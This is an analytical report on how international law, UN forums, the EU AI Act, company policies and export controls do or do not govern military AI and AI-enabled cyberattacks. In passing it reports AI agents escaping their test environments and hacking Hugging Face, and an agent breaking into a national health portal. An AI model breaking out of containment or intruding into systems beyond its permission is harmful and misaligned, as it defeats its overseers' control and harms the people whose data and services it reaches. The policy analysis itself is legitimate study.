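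Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations and, according to RBC-Ukraine, wanted to finish them within a year. Campaigners had asked for the same timetable in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The United States wanted five years, while France promoted a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

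In September the US delegation argued that an instrument would need more detailed legal and technical work than before, with more sessions each year and specialist subgroups. The gaps in the September text suggest that this is at least partly true, and that the American timetable is not simply a delay. But Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that governments can agree on treaties in 15 months, and five years is a very long time for a technology that soldiers are updating overnight.

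Russia left little time to discuss any of this. On the first day, it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate, which pushed much of the week's work into informal closed meetings. On Thursday, it demanded changes to passages of the report that had nothing to do with autonomous weapons. Delegates were still negotiating on Friday night, according to AFP's *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, published on Head Topics.

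AFP also saw a draft from that night that proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol". The protocol would essentially codify existing IHL on autonomous weapons, address ways to implement it and, where appropriate, develop further rules. The proposal was modest, since a state that believes existing law is sufficient should have little trouble writing it down. A diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations.

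Accounts of who else objected vary. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main obstacles. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays The Guardian, reports that diplomats accused Russia of bad faith but credited the Americans with looking for a consensus. It describes European and NATO states, China and Iran as supporting a new protocol or being open to one, but also lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that opposed a binding law. These statements are hard to reconcile unless some governments were willing to negotiate a protocol they would rather not have. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told journalists that "nobody's innocent"; he thought other countries were sheltering behind Russia.

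On 21 November, the conference agreed to give the Group of Governmental Experts two years to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The group will also make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, A News reports. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He expects the work to clarify which weapons international humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

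The absence of the word "negotiate" from the mandate probably matters less than campaigners fear. A mandate to "elaborate" will not stop the 128 parties from agreeing on a treaty in 2028 if they all want one, and a mandate to "negotiate" would not have forced Russia to agree if it still doesn't. Leaving the instrument's legal nature open is a greater loss, because delegations can now spend two years arguing about that instead of about drones.

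In the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that it could be viewed positively or negatively. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said states were putting the problem off for another two years. Nakamitsu also complained, though this drew less attention, that procedural disputes had prevented the conference from reviewing how states carry out the CCW's existing rules, one of the main reasons for holding such a conference.

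### Votes in the General Assembly

UN General Assembly votes show what most governments want better than consensus talks do. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports that 156 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the Assembly's disarmament committee in the autumn of 2025. The resolution, which the United States and Russia opposed, called on the CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". Its successor, which 163 states supported in October 2026, went further by calling for the negotiation of an instrument.

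The Assembly has also dealt with military AI beyond autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 159 states voted for a first resolution on the subject, and only Russia and North Korea voted against. A follow-up resolution in 2025 arranged informal discussions in Geneva for 2026. These resolutions attract support partly because they call for little more than an exchange of views among governments.

A 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command systems met more opposition. It passed in committee with roughly 115 votes in favour, but more than 40 states abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against it. The United States did so even though it already had an understanding with China about human control over the use of nuclear weapons. States without nuclear weapons can express their views by large majorities, but they don't operate the command systems the resolution addresses.

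### The Political Declaration and the summits

Voluntary agreements have covered more of military AI than the CCW has. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 states have endorsed it. These states pledge to conduct legal reviews, test their systems rigorously, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration applies to military AI in general, so it covers targeting software such as Maven as well as weapons. Russia and China have not endorsed it. An early version included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the final version left it out.

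The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, have a similar scope and have been losing the support of China and the United States. Both countries endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the Seoul blueprint a year later, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither country signed, and only 35 of the 85 governments present did, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine.

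The principles had not become more demanding. They dealt with familiar subjects such as human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Voluntary agreements are supposed to attract states that would never accept a treaty. The summits attracted such states at first, but a new government that dislikes a voluntary text can easily abandon it.

### Does existing law suffice?

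Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that most CCW parties already wanted a binding instrument in 2021, while a minority held that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. Some states in that minority had the most to lose from new restrictions, but their argument is stronger than critics usually acknowledge.

General rules work well when technology changes. If governments had written detailed rules for autonomous weapons in 2014, when the CCW first took up the subject, they would have been thinking of machines very different from today's drones. A rule against indiscriminate attacks applies whatever weapon the attacker uses. The United States made a similar point in a 2024 submission, explaining that it had not thought a working definition necessary because IHL applies to every weapon system. It later accepted that disagreement about the subject of the talks was making them harder.

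A specific ban could also prohibit something useful. Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons have large advantages and could reduce harm in war. The 2025 resolution of the UN General Assembly also recognises that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances". A machine has no fear for its own life and can wait for a clearer picture, so it isn't obvious that more human control always saves lives. The crew of the USS Vincennes controlled their missiles when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* recounts that the United States has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control".

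The strike on Minab is the most awkward case for anyone who wants new rules, because people carried out the existing law badly and might have done the same with a new protocol.

The reply is that general duties leave too much unsettled when a machine selects the target. Under international humanitarian law, people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that they are not attacking civilians. *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) comes from Aurel Sari's research on how this duty applies to autonomous weapons. Suppose a drone matches a camera image to a stored profile of a tank. One lawyer could say that the commander verified the target in advance by testing the software, while another could say that nobody can verify an object that no human has seen. Both are applying the same rule, so restating it will not settle their disagreement.

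Austria worries that without a common approach, governments will develop "a myriad of national approaches". In September the United States asked for further work on how existing international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, which more or less concedes that applying it is difficult. If experts need several more years to work out what the law means, it is not yet much help to an officer using a drone. A treaty isn't necessarily the answer, since detailed guidance could clarify some of the same points. But states can ignore guidance more easily, and Türkiye's reservations show how quickly a state can deprive a non-binding text of practical effect.

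Specific rules can also apply earlier, before a weapon is used. Existing law protects a surrendering soldier, but if a drone fails to recognise raised hands, the law can only assign blame afterwards. The ban the ICRC wants would keep such a drone off the battlefield. In 1995, the CCW parties banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, even though IHL already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

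Existing law is probably enough to condemn most bad attacks by AI-improved weapons after they happen. It is much less useful for deciding in advance how to test a weapon, how long it may search for targets or when an update needs a new review. New rules on those points could help. The draft protocol that AFP saw would mostly have repeated the principles of IHL, and a protocol that did only that would add little.

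### What the talks leave out

Even a strong protocol on LAWS would miss most of the ways AI improves weapons, because it would cover only autonomous attacks. UNODA's *What are LAWS?* gives the example of software that draws an operator's attention to notable objects but cannot act on them. Such software can make an attack faster and deadlier, but it remains outside the talks.

Maven also falls outside the elements' description of autonomous weapons, because people approved the targets it proposed, so the elements would not have covered the strike on Minab. The description could even give armies a reason to keep a human in the process for appearances. An officer who approves a target every few seconds keeps a system outside the rules without protecting anybody. In den Bosch's reading closes part of this loophole by counting any weapon that is able to attack without the officer, but it still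 excludes targeting systems that need his approval.

The elements leave out AI used in design and testing for a different reason. They concern how states develop and use a LAWS, and an AI model that helps engineers build a longer-range missile is not part of one. The talks also do not deal with AI agents that attack computer networks, even though such an agent may choose and attack its targets with less human involvement than any drone. These agents are left out because they target machines and the CCW is about conventional weapons.

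Some of this narrowness is sensible. The group took years to agree on a description of one kind of weapon, and adding every military use of AI would probably have prevented any agreement. But SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align these talks with the broader discussion of military AI. The GGE's September 2026 meeting in Geneva included the broader subject as part of a lunchtime side event. The event's title in the official programme included "Military AI Beyond Weapons" (UNODA, 2026).

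### Results on the five tests

| Framework | Scope | Legal force | Membership | Checking | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General IHL | Covers all attacks in armed conflict, with or without AI | Binding | All states, though not all have joined every treaty | Investigations, mostly after an attack | Restrains some conduct, but often broken |
| Article 36 reviews | Cover new weapons; unclear on software updates and targeting tools | Binding on parties to Additional Protocol I | Over 170 states, without the US, Israel or India | States review themselves, often in secret | Few states have a known procedure |
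| CCW elements of 2026 | Cover autonomous attack, but not decision support | Not binding; new instrument due by 2028 | 128 parties, including the US, Russia and China | None | Too early to judge |
| General Assembly resolutions | Cover autonomous weapons, military AI and nuclear command | Not binding | Open to all UN members; major powers often opposed | None | Added pressure for negotiations |
| Political Declaration | Covers military AI broadly | Voluntary | Nearly 60 states, without Russia or China | None | No demonstrated change |
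| REAIM summits | Cover military AI broadly | Voluntary | 35 states signed in 2026, without the US or China | None | Declining support from major powers |

The agreements with the widest scope have the least legal force, and the US and China are now staying out of one of them. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has kept every major military power in its talks by limiting them to one kind of weapon and giving each power a veto.

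There is little evidence that international rules change a government's conduct, even when that government wrote them. The United States drafted the Political Declaration, but Central Command cut its civilian-harm team before the strike on Minab. No international agreement on weapons required it to keep one.

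## Why rules for general-purpose AI leave out most military use

Targeting software such as Maven runs on AI models that civilians also use, but most rules for AI in general don't cover the military uses that the weapons talks leave out. This is because governments usually insist on a *military exclusion*, a clause or mandate that leaves defence or national security uses outside an agreement.

### Where each agreement stops

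The EU's AI Act of 2024 binds companies that sell AI in the EU. Its second article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. An explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, covers systems with both military and civilian uses. A company that sells a system for both purposes must comply with the Act. If an army adopts a civilian system, the Act doesn't cover the army's use, even if the software is unchanged. A military system loses its exemption if the police use it for law enforcement, even temporarily.

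The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty excludes defence outright: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention" (Council of Europe (2024)). Countries that join also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still comply with international law. Research on unreleased systems is exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights. A test in which an AI agent broke into real patient records would probably meet that condition, so the treaty comes closer than the UN's cyber norms to covering accidental intrusions.

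The treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and only the EU had ratified it by September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Israel and Japan. China took no part in the drafting, so it could join only after the treaty takes effect and with every party's agreement, under the rules described in Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024).

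The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who summarise existing research in an annual report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and others together for up to two days a year. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) restricts both to "the non-military domain".

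Diplomats tightened that limit as they negotiated. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a draft from June, applied the words "non-military domain" only to the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states decided to set up the two bodies. In the next draft, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. That phrase might have let the Panel consider a military use that bore on a civilian question, but the final wording leaves much less room to do so.

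Russia's draft resolution supporting the Panel and the Dialogue also excludes military use, Kommersant reports. A General Assembly committee approved it in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions (47 according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). Brazil, India and China voted in favour. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies, and the EU objected that it tried to influence a separate UN process before the substantive discussions had begun. None of the objections that EconoTimes reports concerned the military exclusion, which may be one of the few parts of the text that both sides liked. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

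The G7's 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct does not exclude military use, but it is addressed to the organisations that develop advanced AI. According to Boulanin and colleagues, developers should, under the code, evaluate and reduce risks, report what their systems should not be used for, and share information about incidents. The risks it lists include help with weapons development and offensive cyber operations. But the code is voluntary and has no rules for a defence ministry that buys the finished model.

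The declarations of the AI summits have a similar weakness, since none of them limits what armies may do with a model. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in areas such as cyber security (Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). In Seoul the next year, leading companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The 2025 Paris declaration was mainly about inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain did not sign it. The 2026 summit in New Delhi concentrated on development and access. France promoted a declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons at the time of the Paris summit, but it was a separate text with far fewer supporters.

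### Why governments insist on the exclusion

One reason is that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU had limited power to regulate it. The extent of that limit is open to dispute. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the AI Act's national security exemption contradicts earlier EU case law.

Military secrecy is another obstacle to applying these rules. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give regulators technical documentation and to publish a summary of their training data. An enemy could use a similar summary for a targeting system to learn which vehicles were missing from its training data. There is good reason not to publish such details, but the risk does little to justify withholding them from an inspector with a security clearance.

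The EU's best argument is that civilian rules are meant to stop products from harming people, so they suit weapons badly. The recital therefore calls public international law the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. This argument would be more convincing if international law had detailed rules on testing and updating such systems, but the experts in Geneva failed to agree on such rules in September 2026.

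Governments also exempt military use to get their civilian agreements signed. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the treaty's exemptions as "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". The United States and Israel seem very unlikely to sign a text that would let other governments discuss their targeting software.

States that exclude military AI from one agreement can still address it in another. In 2024 the United States and China each sponsored a General Assembly resolution on civilian AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also stressed the importance of the military side and was open to a separate resolution on it, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. Later that year, in its first resolution on military AI, the Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on the subject, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons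 systems (United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*).

Civilian AI has a standing panel of scientists. The UN General Assembly chose its members from more than 2,600 candidates and appointed them by 117 votes to two (Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). Military AI has no equivalent, so diplomats who disagree about what a targeting system can do have no common assessment to consult.

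### When one model serves both kinds of user

The exclusion matters mainly because armies and civilians can use the same AI. If a European army uses an ordinary commercial model to draft target lists, the Act's rules on AI systems do not apply to that use. The Act's duties on general-purpose models are separate, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains, and the exclusion mentions only "AI systems". So the developer must still document the model it sells to civilians and, if the model is among the most capable, test it for serious risks. But the Act doesn't require anyone to test how often the model mistakes a school for a barracks.

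A defence contractor that retrains the model for the army will often escape the developer's duties as well. Under the European Commission's guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on those duties only if the change is large. The rough threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original, and teaching a model to recognise one country's armoured vehicles would take far less.

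Regulators may also learn less about the model's faults when an army uses it. A civilian customer who finds that the model invents facts can complain to the authorities, but an army that finds the same fault has good reasons to keep it secret. The public learned of the chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship's cargo, for example, only because four people talked to CNN.

Someone also has to decide which uses count as military. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* raises this question about European defence companies, which are already deploying AI under what it calls a sweeping exemption. The Act covers the police but not the intelligence services, and either could use a system for tracking terrorism suspects. Under the recital, civilian use brings a military system back under the Act, but this depends on regulators finding out about that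 use.

### The hole between the forums

Boulanin and colleagues describe how UN bodies neglect the question of how people could turn civilian AI into a weapon. Negotiators of the Global Digital Compact largely left it out because military use was beyond their scope, while the CCW and the REAIM summits concentrated on AI developed for armed forces. National governments divide the work in much the same way. An economy ministry often leads on responsible AI, a cyber agency deals with hacking, and a defence or foreign ministry deals with weapons.

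In July 2026, some states widened the gap in rules for military AI by asking the Global Mechanism not to duplicate AI discussions held elsewhere. The effect depends on what the AI is doing.

For cyberattacks, the gap is smaller than the mandates suggest. A gang that extorts hospitals is not a military user, so the Panel can study how AI helps it. An intelligence service that does the same falls under the Global Mechanism, where delegates kept raising AI despite the request, as UNIDIR's summary shows. The subject has also reached the Security Council, where Microsoft executive Frederick Humphries said in November that the median time from the discovery of a weakness to a working attack was now under 24 hours, according to EconoTimes.

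An army's use of a commercial model to choose targets gets much less attention. The Panel and the Dialogue cannot consider it, and the CCW talks cover it only if the weapon attacks without a human decision. Otherwise, it is covered only by the disarmament committee's exchanges of views and by voluntary texts that the United States or China has declined to sign.

An engineer's use of a civilian model to design a missile part is the least covered case of all. It falls outside the Panel's mandate because its purpose is military, and the CCW talks don't cover it either. The General Assembly could change the Panel's mandate when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. Even under the present wording, the Panel could probably assess how well a model designs parts that survive heat and vibration, provided the assessment didn't address their use in missiles.

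### Company safeguards and the EU code

Most day-to-day control over general-purpose models comes from the companies that make them. A *safety framework* is a company's own plan for testing a model for dangerous abilities and responding to any it finds. A *usage policy* lists what customers may not do with the model. Companies enforce these policies with filters, identity checks, request limits and bans. Boston Dynamics developed ways to detect whether someone has mounted a gun on one of its robot dogs.

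Companies told Boulanin and colleagues that these measures had stopped many forms of misuse quickly. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the published frameworks are general and the companies say more detail would help attackers. The tests also require difficult judgements, such as when a model helps "significantly" with a biological weapon.

The larger problem is that companies can rewrite their own rules. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024. A year later, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Anthropic kept its restrictions, and the Pentagon replaced it with competitors. A usage policy can keep one company out of a military project, but it will rarely stop the project if other companies can do the work.

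The EU has turned part of this voluntary practice into law. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and those who sign the EU's code of practice agree to include cyber offence among them. This means estimating whether a model could help someone carry out a large attack, and strengthening its safeguards if it could. Signatories also promise to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. If a signatory's AI agent broke into a foreign health service, the Office might therefore learn of it before the affected country did.

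The code is voluntary and carries no fines, as Boulanin and colleagues pointed out in 2025, but the duties in the Act behind it are binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* reports that fines depend on a company's worldwide turnover. They could affect American and Chinese developers that want European customers, but they matter little to a laboratory that works only for its own army.

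### Export controls

Export controls, by contrast, often exist because of military use. The main multilateral system is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members have kept common lists of arms and sensitive civilian goods since 1996. Its 42 member states include Russia and the United States but not China or Israel. It isn't a treaty, and each government applies the lists through its own laws and decides which exports to license.

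In 2013 the members added controls related to *intrusion software*, meaning software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections to take or change data or run outside instructions. The controls cover products specially designed to create, deliver or command intrusion software, such as the console from which a police force operates spyware, but not the intrusion software itself. Security researchers still feared that they would need a licence to warn a foreign company about a flaw, so in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

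A general-purpose model does not fit this entry, even if it is good at intrusion, because it was not specially designed for that purpose. An attack framework such as ARTEX might fit, but the lists exempt software that anyone can freely obtain. Updating the lists requires consensus, which has been hard to reach since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Several Western governments have responded by adopting matching controls on advanced technology outside the Arrangement.

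US controls go further, and since October 2022 have required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, partly because China could use the chips to develop weapons and speed up military decisions. The policy became less strict in January 2026, when the Commerce Department began to review licence applications for some powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

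The US government has been less consistent about model weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It exempted open-weight models, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May before companies had to comply. Yet in mid-2026 the government used an export-control directive to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two models, and other governments had no say in either decision.

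### Does control at the source make the exclusion harmless?

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that a rule can restrain armies without mentioning them. If a developer removes a dangerous ability before release, neither criminals nor soldiers can use it. Good security also keeps foreign intelligence services from stealing the model's weights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* justifies placing duties on developers by noting that one model ends up in many other products. Checking a few developers is easier than checking everyone who uses their models, and it doesn't require an army to reveal anything.

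Removing dangerous abilities from a general-purpose model works best for those that almost no civilian needs, such as making a nerve agent. Hacking is harder to remove because defenders need many of the same skills, and military planning is harder still. Summarising reports, recognising vehicles and scheduling deliveries together make up much of what a targeting system does, but they are also ordinary commercial tasks that a developer could not remove without ruining the product.

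Large military customers can also negotiate different safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic announced models for US national security agencies that refuse less often when they handle classified material. That is sensible for analysts who have to read about terrorism, but tests of the public version may not show how the government version behaves. A state can also take an open-weight model and remove the safeguards itself.

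Controls at the source therefore offer some protection against criminals, small armed groups and governments that depend on foreign suppliers. They offer much less against the United States or China, whose armed forces can draw on domestic developers.

### Results on the five tests

| Framework | Scope | Legal force | Membership | Checking | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Cover cyber risk from general-purpose models, but not military use of AI systems | Act binding; code voluntary | 27 EU states, and foreign companies that sell there | AI Office can demand information and impose fines | Too early to judge |
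| Council of Europe convention | Excludes national defence | Binding once in force | 20 signatories; only the EU had ratified by September 2026 | Parties would review it together | None yet |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | Non-military AI only | Not binding | All UN members | None | Too early to judge |
| G7 code of conduct | Covers developers, including weapons and cyber risks | Voluntary | G7 and other supporting states | Companies report on themselves | Some influence on company practice |
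| AI summit declarations | Cover risks from advanced models, with no limits on armies | Voluntary | Varies; US and China both signed at Bletchley | None | Led companies to publish safety frameworks |
| Company frameworks and usage policies | Differ by company | Mostly voluntary; customers bound by contract | Leading developers | Mostly internal | Stop some misuse; armies can switch supplier |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Covers some hacking products, but not general-purpose models or free tools | Voluntary; binding through national law | 42 states, without China or Israel | National licensing | Unclear for AI |
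| US export controls | Cover advanced chips and, at times, access to models | Binding under US law | One state, with effects abroad | Licensing and investigations | Restrict supply, but Chinese models remain only months behind |

The US chip controls are the only entry that is both binding and aimed at military use. They restrict other countries' armed forces, but the Pentagon doesn't need an export licence to use an American model in the United States.

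## The case for national and bilateral measures instead of binding global rules

Opponents of new global rules prefer measures like US export controls on chips, which one government can adopt, enforce and change by itself. Most accept that AI makes cyberattacks and weapons more dangerous. They doubt that a treaty among rivals would reduce the danger, and some think it would mainly help countries that cheat.

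The US government made this case at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France, which held the presidency that month, had called the meeting, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the Council should address AI because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or create new global structures. He warned that dialogue must not "drift towards global governance", dpa-AFX reported.

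Kratsios had rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" before the same Council a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Serious incidents since then had not changed the American position. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Australia's prime minister disclosed the breach of the Medicare portal on the day of the debate. A supporter of the US position could argue that both incidents were accidents at an American company, which the US government can regulate without other countries' consent.

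### Acting at home

The US government has begun to take national measures, which is good evidence for the case against binding global rules. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed an accord with the Trump administration. By the end of 2026, each must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. By 31 January 2027, they must also have minimum internal controls, partly to stop models from getting into other systems unexpectedly. The US has therefore gone further on accidental intrusions in a few months than any international body. But the accord doesn't cover Chinese developers, and a later administration could let it lapse.

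US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wants developers to be held responsible for what their agents do. He blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and said that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful even when no foreign inspector checks its work. It does much less to deter a gang that runs a downloaded model and has no assets a court can seize.

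Better defences are the other half of the national approach. At the Council's 2025 debate, Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said the only way forward was "resilience", according to the United Nations summary. A well-defended hospital is safer from criminals, foreign intelligence services and runaway AI agents, and its government doesn't have to trust any of them. However, this works best for rich countries, because a country as small as Kiribati can't build a British-style cyber agency.

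### Advantage and defence

President Trump objects to limits because the leading country has more to lose from them. CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that, after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September, he said China wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". He put the lead at a year or more and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". If both countries slowed down, China would have time to catch up, and if China only pretended to slow down, it could overtake the United States. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows that such cheating can happen on a large scale.

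Chinese commentators gave the opposite explanation for the same talks, Asia Times reported before the summit. They thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Each side could therefore take a proposal for limits as a sign that the other was losing. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

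The American lead in cyber operations may be shorter than Trump believes. Open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, are only a few months behind closed ones. A lead that short is easy to lose, so Trump has some reason to protect it. It is also a poor basis for security, because the attackers of autumn 2026 did well with cheap models far behind the frontier.

Bessent also told CNBC that American laboratories must stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Defenders need models that are good at finding flaws, and an agreement that banned such models would deprive hospitals and banks of them while criminals kept their copies.

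But this is an argument against banning abilities, and most of the rules under discussion at the UN concern conduct. A government can keep the best hacking model in the world and still promise not to use it on hospitals. If a government had to warn another country that an agent had broken into that country's health service, it would suffer some embarrassment but lose hardly any military advantage.

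Restraint conflicts more sharply with defence in the case of weapons, because a ship under attack by dozens of drones may not have time for a person to approve each shot. Even so, the ICRC's proposed limits would let autonomous weapons shoot down most incoming missiles and drones, but would forbid autonomous attacks on people, where the military need is harder to show.

### Horowitz's objection

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, worries less about cheating than about whether treaty talks are realistic. In February 2026 he wrote that diplomats tend to emphasise the risks of military AI while armed forces everywhere are hurrying to adopt it. He warned that the talks could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities" (quoted in Hiebert, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*).

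The Geneva talks give his argument some support, because they left out Maven, probably the most consequential military AI system of the war in Iran, and did not settle when updated software needs a new legal review.

Yet a more realistic text would not necessarily persuade the major powers to join. The United States and China declined to sign the A Coruña principles that month, although these were voluntary and contained little beyond what a competent army would want anyway. Horowitz's warning seems a better argument for including more officers and engineers in the talks than for leaving the talks. Hiebert, who shares his concern about the gap, wants middle powers to write a code of conduct now and preserve it until the military powers see its value.

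### Where the powers stand in both fields

Several governments want binding rules for cyber operations but not for autonomous weapons, or the reverse.

| | New binding cyber rules | Binding rules on autonomous weapons | Preferred approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed | Opposed | National measures, narrow deals with rivals |
| Russia | Wants a UN convention | Resisted a binding mandate | A cyber treaty; existing law for weapons |
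| China | Favours new UN rules | Supports a ban on a narrow class | UN rules, its own governance initiative, talks with Washington |
| United Kingdom | Opposed | Reluctant | Existing law, voluntary codes, better defences |
| France | Opposed | Open to a mix of binding and non-binding rules | Existing law, voluntary codes, a role for the Security Council |
| States leading the push for a weapons treaty | Divided | Want negotiations now | A protocol, within the CCW if possible |

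Russia's two positions may both follow from its interests, even though they look inconsistent. It sees large advantages in autonomous weapons and is using drones in a major war. Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who said in 2023 that many delegations prioritized human control but Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". A cyber treaty would do little to constrain Russia if Russia could break the rules without anyone proving it, which is roughly what France suspects.

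China's own papers support new rules in both fields, with qualifications. In a 2021 position paper on cyberspace, China called for rules made at the UN and urged caution about applying the law of armed conflict to computer networks. On weapons, a working paper that China gave the Geneva experts in 2022 separates "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. It describes the unacceptable ones as lethal, free of human control through the whole task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in killing, and able to learn to do things that people did not expect. If a ban covered only weapons with all five features, China could support it and give up almost nothing, because few armies would want such weapons anyway.

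China's armed forces are meanwhile developing many AI systems that the ban would not cover. Hiebert describes a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests since 2022. The researchers found prototypes of AI that can pilot unmanned combat vehicles, respond to cyberattacks, and identify and strike targets.

At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for open-source development and more international cooperation, and invited other countries to join China's governance initiative. He also accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep a technological monopoly. This position suits Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. It also appeals to countries that can't build their own models, and China had already formed AI partnerships with 28 states in July, Asia Times reports.

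No natural coalition exists for a single treaty on cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Ireland wants negotiations on autonomous weapons but sees little need for new cyber law, while Brazil is open to both. Cuba is one of the few states that have long called for both, but it has little influence over the countries that build the technology.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have continued to make small agreements. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their accounts of the meeting, but neither said how the other could check that humans had kept control.

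China and the United States held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations in September 2026, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese one. According to 信報, Bessent hoped future talks would produce a shared understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors in cyberspace.

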